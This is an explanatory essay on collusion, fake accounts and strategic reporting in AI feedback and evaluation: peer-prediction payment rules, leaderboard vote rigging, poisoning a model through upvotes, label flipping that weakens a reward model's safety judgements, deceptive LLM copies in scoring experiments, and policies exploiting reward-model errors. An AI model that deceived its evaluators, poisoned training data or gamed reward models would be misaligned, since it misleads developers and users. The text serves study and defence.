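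When bidders compete to buy, colluders understate what they would pay. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that this substantially reduces welfare only when the coalition is large. But no auction can stop every coalition because, as *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) notes, all sellers can raise their prices together. The paper's narrower goal is to ensure that sellers who would lose with honest bids can't profit by colluding, and that no seller can profit from using several identities.

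### Raters who agree on an answer

Peer prediction is more vulnerable to collusion because it pays raters for agreeing. In the plumber example, an honest customer earns about $1.41 on average. If all customers report bad service regardless of the service they received, each earns $2.62 every time. No customer gains by reporting good service instead, because that report would match no one else's.

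Jurca and Faltings classify coalitions by whether all raters or only some can join, whether members can follow different strategies, and whether they can pay one another. The table shows what a payment rule can achieve in each case, provided that colluders who don't share their pay plan before they see the work.

| Who can collude | Same strategy, no side payments | Different strategies, no side payments | Different strategies and side payments |
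|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | Honesty can be the only equilibrium | Honesty can be the best-paid equilibrium, but never the only one | Nothing works |
| Some raters | Honesty could always be the only equilibrium in simulations | Honesty can usually be best whatever the other colluders do, if at most half collude | One honest report is enough, but payments can be very high |

No payment rule works in the top right-hand case because the coalition picks the reports with the highest total payment and shares the money. Timing also matters, because raters who talk after seeing the work may know exactly what everyone else will report. When a rater knows this, her pay depends only on her own report. The same report then pays best whether the work was good or bad, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly better in both cases.

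To deter collusion on a single answer, Jurca and Faltings compare each report with several others and pay nothing when they all agree. Even good plumbers disappoint some customers, so complete agreement is suspicious. In the plumber example with four customers, their formula pays a customer $6.29 for saying "good" if exactly two of the other three say "good", and $12.37 for saying "bad" if exactly two of them say "bad". A customer who contradicts the other three when they all agree gets a tiny amount, and any other report earns nothing. An honest customer earns $1.82 on average, and four customers who always say "bad" earn nothing.

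Customers with assigned roles can still beat this scheme. If three always say "bad" and one always says "good", the three earn $12.37 each, the fourth gets almost nothing, and none of them gains by switching. Jurca and Faltings remove this equilibrium by moving the tiny payment from contradiction to unanimity, so that the fourth customer prefers to join the others and they all end up with almost nothing. But this fix assumes the four meet only once. Over many jobs, they can take turns in the low-paid role and average $9.28 per report, sharing the earnings without side payments.

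The designer's job is much easier when some raters stay honest. If two of the four customers collude, Jurca and Faltings find payments under which each colluder earns $1 more by being honest, whatever the other reports. An honest customer then earns $1.25 on average, less than under the original scheme. In 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 raters, resisting collusion cost almost nothing while fewer than a third of raters colluded, but the cost rose exponentially beyond that. Once more than half collude, their reports can offset any pattern in the honest ones, and no payments can make honesty a colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do.

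Jurca and Faltings consider only raters who follow fixed strategies, while Kong and colleagues also allow raters to randomise. Kong and colleagues show that when there are two possible answers and one is more common, a suitable scoring rule and a small change to the mechanism give the honest equilibrium a higher payoff than any other. This helps if raters are choosing between equilibria, but it doesn't prevent collusion by a group that can enforce an agreement.

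### How large a coalition has to be

Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) study how many colluders peer prediction can withstand in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*. In their example, 100 raters each see a high or low signal of quality, and two-thirds of signals are high. A rater with a high signal expects 80% of the others to have one too, and a rater with a low signal expects 60% of the others to have a low signal. Each rater's pay is her average score against everyone else's reports under the Brier rule, a proper scoring rule based on squared error.

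An honest rater in an honest crowd averages 0.627. A colluder who always reports "high" averages only 0.52 against honest raters but 0.92 against fellow colluders. With $k$ colluders, the agreement pays if

$$\frac{(100-k)\cdot 0.52 + (k-1)\cdot 0.92}{99} > 0.627,$$

which requires at least 28 of them. Han and colleagues prove that no cleverer joint strategy works for a smaller group. A logarithmic score raises the number only to 29.

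More cautious colluders might insist on a gain whichever signal they see. Someone with a low signal knows that many honest raters will report "low", so she loses more by reporting "high". A coalition of these cautious colluders needs 45 members.

In the plumber example, a group that always says "bad" does better than an honest crowd if it makes up more than about 38% of each member's possible partners. But the scheme begins to fail earlier, once such reports exceed about 28% of the total. An honest customer who knows about them then expects fewer than 63% of reports to be good even after good service, so she earns more by saying "bad" herself, even if the coalition never contacts her.

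### Deceptive models among honest ones

The theorems in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* cover the case where one participant deceives and the others stay honest. To see what happens when more than one deceives, Qiu and colleagues ran four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructed one, two or three of them to deceive, and scored them with the same method.

With Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive. When two or three were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher, so a developer who trained on those scores would have rewarded deception. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

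Qiu and colleagues also compared a single copy's scores when it was honest and when it was deceptive, holding the other three copies fixed. With the small expert, honesty scored higher on balance in all three mixtures. This comparison matters for training because it measures whether a model gains by changing its own behaviour. Comparing different copies, which matters for choosing which model to trust, gave less consistent results.

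These tests probably understate the danger from real collusion. The deceptive copies had instructions to mislead, but nothing in the set-up made them agree on a false answer. Copies that did agree on one would predict each other's answers much better.

### One owner, many accounts

Colluding to move the median harms some member of the coalition, which normally deters it. This deterrent disappears when one person controls all the coalition's accounts, because she can coordinate them perfectly and doesn't care which one loses. If the rater at 9 in the earlier example opens two more accounts, the reports become 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 5 to 7. If she opens four, it rises to 9.

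Random dictatorship fails more gradually than the median. If one of 100 raters opens ten extra accounts, her chance of being drawn rises from 1% to 10%. Under a median, ten extra accounts might barely move the target, but a majority of accounts gives her complete control.

Splitting can also save money under VCG. Suppose groups 1 and 2 from the payment table are really one company with twice the members. If it registers honestly as one group, it pays 0.217. If it registers as two groups but otherwise reports truthfully, the two charges total 0.120. If it also exaggerates, it keeps 1.553, compared with 1.283 if it is honest throughout.

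Reward models can create the same problem without any motive. Suppose a developer combines five reward models, three of which are near-copies trained from the same starting point on the same data. Let each model's error on a response have a standard deviation of 1, with identical errors in the three copies and independent errors otherwise. The average of the five then has an error of 0.66, instead of 0.45 for five independent models, which makes it about as accurate as an average of 2.3 independent models. The median does worse. It protects against a minority of bad scores, but the copies are a majority, so the middle score always comes from one of them and has an error of 1.

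Less extreme similarity also limits what a developer gains by adding models. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of those models reduces error no more than averaging two independent ones.

In each case, the developer has to decide what counts as one evaluator. Similar reports can't settle this on their own, since thirty people who honestly share a view also give similar labels, and merging them would give a real group too little weight. For accounts, the better evidence is who controls them. For reward models, the developer can compare their training data and starting weights, and check whether the models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

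### Defences and their limits

Random pairing is the easiest defence for peer prediction. If raters can choose their partners, two friends are enough to cheat. With random pairing in a pool of 1,000 raters, those friends are paired on only one task in 999 on average. Han and colleagues also mention short time limits, which give raters less time to talk after they see a task. Neither measure helps if all the raters take instructions from the same manager, as could happen if one vendor supplies all the labels. Using several vendors and pairing raters across them would be safer.

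Raters can also coordinate through the task, for example by agreeing to accept every response with an even task number. Shuffling the tasks separately for each rater prevents this, but raters can still use the text to coordinate, such as by accepting every response that begins with a vowel.

Questions with known answers let the developer pay raters without comparing them with their peers. Suppose a trusted rater secretly labels a random 5% of the work. The developer can pay only for those tasks and multiply the plumber prices by 20, to about $31 and $52. An honest rater still averages $1.41 per report, while always saying "bad" earns $0.66 and always saying "good" earns $1.16, even if the whole crowd colludes. Raters can then gain from colluding only by sharing what they have seen to better predict the trusted label. The drawbacks are erratic pay and the cost of the trusted labels. For questions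 of value, the developer also has to decide whose judgement counts as the known answer.

This defence is weak against a company that labels everything honestly except comparisons involving its own products. If only 500 of 100,000 comparisons mention those products, a 5% check covers about 25 of them. The developer would have to guess which topics someone might want to slant and check a larger share of those comparisons.

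A cap on each evaluator's weight stops any one evaluator from dominating, but an organisation limited to 5% of the weight can get 20% by registering four times. Caps therefore work only with identity checks, which make extra accounts harder to create but don't stop separate people from colluding.

Other methods try to limit the damage when some of the data is bad. Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the comparisons. They build a set of plausible reward functions and train a policy that does well even under an unfavourable one. Kleine Buening and colleagues later used similar caution against self-interested raters in their median method. In Byzantine learning, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe, many participants compute updates to a shared model, and the developer often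 combines the updates by taking their geometric median. These methods usually assume that most participants are honest.

These methods don't need to know why a label is wrong, so they apply to coalitions as well as to vandals. But no method can recover information that the data no longer contain. Suppose honest raters prefer response A to response B 55% of the time, and a coalition supplying 10% of the labels always picks B. The combined data then favour A only 49.5% of the time. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels may be false and A wins a share $s$ of them all, the honest share can lie anywhere between

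$$\frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Here that means between 43.9% and 55%, so the developer can't tell which response honest raters prefer.

A coalition can also concentrate its labels on one topic. If it supplies 300 of the 500 comparisons that mention a company's products, it controls only 0.3% of the whole dataset but 60% of the data on that topic. A training method that tolerates 1% corruption can still meet its guarantee on average performance while the model recommends those products to everyone who asks.

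## Do real raters and reward models fit the theory?

The guarantees so far assume that an evaluator has a true judgement, cares about the model or the pay, and reports whatever serves that interest. Experiments show that people change their answers when they know an algorithm is learning from them. It is much less clear that they calculate what they will gain, and many labels don't reflect a settled judgement.

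### Do people change their answers to steer a model?

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested 750 people with a music player built for the experiment. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and different groups read different accounts of how the algorithm learned. People who read that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to the algorithms they use in daily life. Some ignore songs they like so that the platform won't recommend too many similar ones.

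A listener who clicks strategically to train her own recommendations gets the whole benefit, while a rater who labels data strategically for a shared model gets very little. Experiments in which people train a model for others are therefore a closer comparison. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less, though both groups treated fairer offers alike. In a second experiment, people who would never face the AI they trained also rejected more of these low offers.

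Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one of the 24 rounds, drawn at random, so rejecting $3 cost them about 0.6 cents on average. But raters also usually lose almost nothing by giving a false label. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same team found that people kept rejecting low offers in a later session, after learning that their answers were no longer used for training.

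That habit makes deliberate steering a less convincing explanation. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives, and Kool suggested that participants might have been following a natural dislike of unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), also by Treiman, Ho and Kool, tried to separate instinct from calculation. Some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. They rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned the most money, both by paying immediately and by teaching the AI to accept low offers.

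The theory can cover raters who care about fairness, because a rater's utility can include anything she cares about. It is less useful if raters answer by instinct, because a strategyproof rule removes the gain from misreporting, and that won't change the answers of someone who never looked for a gain.

### Vote rigging on leaderboards

Public leaderboards give people a stronger reason to cheat, because a high rank brings publicity and revenue to the model's developer. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled votes, much as developers do with raters' labels.

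*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand votes could change the rankings in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena without bot protection. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred extra votes could raise a model's ranking. Any given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so the manipulator also votes on comparisons between other models.

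In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to manipulate a leaderboard, using more than 100,000 past votes for 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes raised some models by up to 20 places. Two other methods raised a target by up to 15 places without false votes. One was to enter ten copies of a well-chosen third model. The other was to ask questions in a language the target handled unusually well; extra comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. Combining the extra copies with chosen questions moved one model up 45 places.

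In the Hungarian case, every vote can be honest. Strategyproofness removes a rater's incentive to lie about the comparisons she is given, but it doesn't stop her from influencing the result when she also chooses the questions. Developers have the same problem when they train on feedback from ordinary users, who choose their own prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, though the developer then has to decide which groups matter.

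These results overstate how far the underlying scores move. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to promote, because a small change in score moves them past several at once. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports a more extreme case where removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. A developer who trains on scores instead of ranks would see a smaller effect, unless training pushes the policy hard towards the top-scoring response.

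The number of false votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of real ones. LMArena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the test data, so an attack that took 10,000 false votes in the test data would take about half a million on the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try their methods on a live site. All three studies show what a manipulator could do, but they don't measure how often manipulation happens.

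In the best-known real case, LMArena's voters presumably reported their preferences honestly, and Meta optimised a model for what they liked. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to the site's voters, and it ranked second. When the official version came out, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well.

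### Feedback from a single user

Users have deliberately steered a deployed model at least once. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Modern systems learn from feedback less directly, but in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could still teach a model falsehoods using only prompts and upvotes. The user gets the model to make a false statement some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears. With 200 such examples among 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an imaginary animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, 100 examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

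The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It produced insecure code 60% of the time, but it repeated the other falsehoods in just 16% of answers, and only after far more false feedback. Training on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation reduced the multiple-choice rate for the imaginary animal from 65% to 11%. This suggests that the training method matters a good deal, although Hillel and colleagues call the result comparable to the main one. The researchers also built the feedback dataset themselves, so they did not test any filters a commercial provider might use.

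Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the false examples, probably because it concerned other subjects. A median wouldn't help here either, because if only one user has rated answers about a topic, her rating is the median.

If she really wants the model to spread the false story, her upvote accurately reports her preference. Under a strategyproof rule, she can't gain by misreporting that preference, but the developer still has to decide whether it should count.

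### Labels without a settled judgement

Other raters have no preference to misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filter flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, also compared each rater's scores for nearly identical items. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the share was 36%. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

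They classified 44 PRISM cases in which a rater gave the same exchange very different scores. In 57%, the content gave no basis for a stable opinion, as with the greeting. In 32%, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and thought of a different consideration the next time. Raters' demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring.

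The more consistent half of raters in PluriHarms scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the inconsistency isn't just random noise that more labels would average out. Discarding inconsistent raters therefore makes the combined judgement stricter. That isn't clearly an improvement, because a rater can be perfectly consistent by scoring every prompt at 100 without reading it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

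Unstable opinions also weaken the case for peer prediction, because it pays two raters for agreeing when both react to the same alarming word in a prompt.

Some users simply don't pay attention. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbots that occasionally ask a user to choose between two answers. The provider can't easily include test questions, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. If $\mu$ is the share of comparisons in which a careful user would pick the stronger model, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

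$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(\mu - \tfrac12\big).$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it 50%. After 100 choices, the provider can usually tell them apart. But the provider has to know $\mu$, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$ or mostly careless with $\mu = 1$.

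The method also treats unusual taste as carelessness, because it can't distinguish a user who reads every answer and prefers the weaker model's plainer style from one who doesn't read the answers.

### When does a false report wrong anyone?

Whether a false report matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has. If her role is to extend the designers' judgement and they ask which answer best fits company policy, she should name the one they would pick, even if she prefers the other. A rule that encourages her to report her own preference would then produce the wrong labels. Coyne notes that the designers have no reason to defer to her if they think she got it wrong.

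If a rater supplies evidence, a false report misleads the people who rely on it. What counts as false depends on the question. A rater who is asked "Is this answer true?" should report what she knows, but if she is asked "Would most people find this offensive?", she should predict other people's opinions, and reporting her own would be a mistake.

Raters with authority are more like a small legislature. Their votes decide what the model should do, so a rater who votes for her second choice to keep out her third isn't lying. She may still be treating the other raters unfairly if she can do this only because she understands the aggregation rule and they don't. Strategyproofness fits this case best because it removes that advantage. A user who floods the system with upvotes has no such authority, because she doesn't represent the wider population.

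The participants who rejected low offers in order to teach an AI to be fair gave misleading evidence of how people usually bargain, but their answers may have been exactly right as instructions for how an AI should bargain.

### Do people answer truthfully for peer prediction payments?

In 2014, Gao and colleagues published the first test of peer prediction with people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes how workers recruited online played the same game repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. Customers in the plumber example could do the same by always reporting bad service. Workers who received a flat payment told the truth more often.

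Kong and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Honest reporting took almost no effort, because workers only had to pass on a signal they had been shown. The experimenters also explained the payments without mentioning that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas a developer would have every reason to mention it.

The effort problem seems more important. Flat pay worked because most people told the truth when they had nothing to lose by it, but it may not get raters to read two long answers. The experiment tested only the original payment scheme, so it doesn't show whether workers would find a way to coordinate under later ones such as the determinant rule.

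### Which reward models are strategic?

A frozen reward model can't respond to incentives. It gives a response the same score whether the developer takes the mean or the median of several models, and regardless of what policy training produces. In Sun and colleagues' analysis of misreported reward models, the strategic party is the group that submits the model.

That group doesn't have to write false scores by hand if it controls the training labels. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features inside a reward model and uses them to choose which preference labels to flip. Flipping 0.5% to 5% of labels substantially damaged the model's judgement of safety but left its scores for ordinary chat largely intact. A buyer who tested the reward model only on ordinary chat could easily miss the damage.

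The judges in Peer Elicitation Games keep learning and adapt to the rule that scores their reports, much as paid raters do. Making the final aggregation rule strategyproof wouldn't affect them, because their training doesn't reward them for the resulting policy.

### When the policy exploits the scores

Even when every evaluator is honest, the model being trained can exploit their errors. Training favors responses with high scores, and some scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. Suppose a policy picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen response's score will be about 3.2 too high on average, even though the reward model is unbiased. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to about 1.4.

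Strategyproofness doesn't stop the policy from exploiting evaluators' mistakes, because the policy changes the responses they judge and never submits a report. For example, drawing one reward model at random and training on it is strategyproof, but it lets the policy exploit every mistake that model makes.

The best way for a developer to combine several reward models depends on their errors. This table gives five models' scores for some invented responses.

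| Response | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that one model dislikes | 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 7.0 | 8 | 3 |
| Mediocre answer | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 30 | 7.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Nonsense that three models overrate | 2 | 2, 2, 30, 30, 30 | 18.8 | 30 | 2 |
| Padded answer that all models overrate | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9 |

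If the policy can produce only the first three responses, the mean selects nonsense, the median selects the good answer and the lowest score selects the mediocre one. Once the policy can produce the fourth response, the median also selects nonsense. The lowest score fails only once the policy can produce the padded answer, which every model wrongly scores highly. Capping scores at 10 would stop the mean from selecting either kind of nonsense, but not the padded answer.

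Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious rules for combining reward models' scores. One used the lowest score, and the other subtracted a penalty from the mean when the models disagreed. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. When the policy picked the best of many sampled responses, both rules almost eliminated the harm from over-optimizing the scores. With reinforcement learning, the rules reduced this harm, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the initial policy prevented it.

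*Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and colleagues, reached a less hopeful conclusion because the policy still exploited flaws that all the reward models in an ensemble shared, such as overrating answers written as lists. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. In Coste and colleagues' set-up, the small models all learned from the same large one, which may have left fewer shared flaws for the policy to exploit.

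Recent evidence suggests much stronger judges still share weaknesses. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rephrased the abstracts of scientific papers without changing their content or knowing which model would review them. The strongest attack raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. If both models rated the same abstracts, the average of their ratings would rise by about 1.1 points. Rewriting cost about a dollar per paper, and a policy in training can try far more variations than an author would.

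The study didn't combine the two reviewers or train a policy against them, so it doesn't show which combining rule would hold up best. It does give developers a reason to look for judges that fail in different ways before choosing between the mean and the median.

Taking the median score for each response doesn't protect against lying either. The median's guarantee applies when each evaluator reports an ideal point on a single scale. Suppose three suppliers' reward models give response X scores of 8, 5 and 4, and response Y scores of 6, 7 and 3. The medians are 5 and 6, so Y wins. The first supplier prefers X and can make it win by scoring Y at 0, which lowers Y's median to 3. Taking the lowest score is even easier to manipulate, because any supplier can veto a response by scoring it very low.
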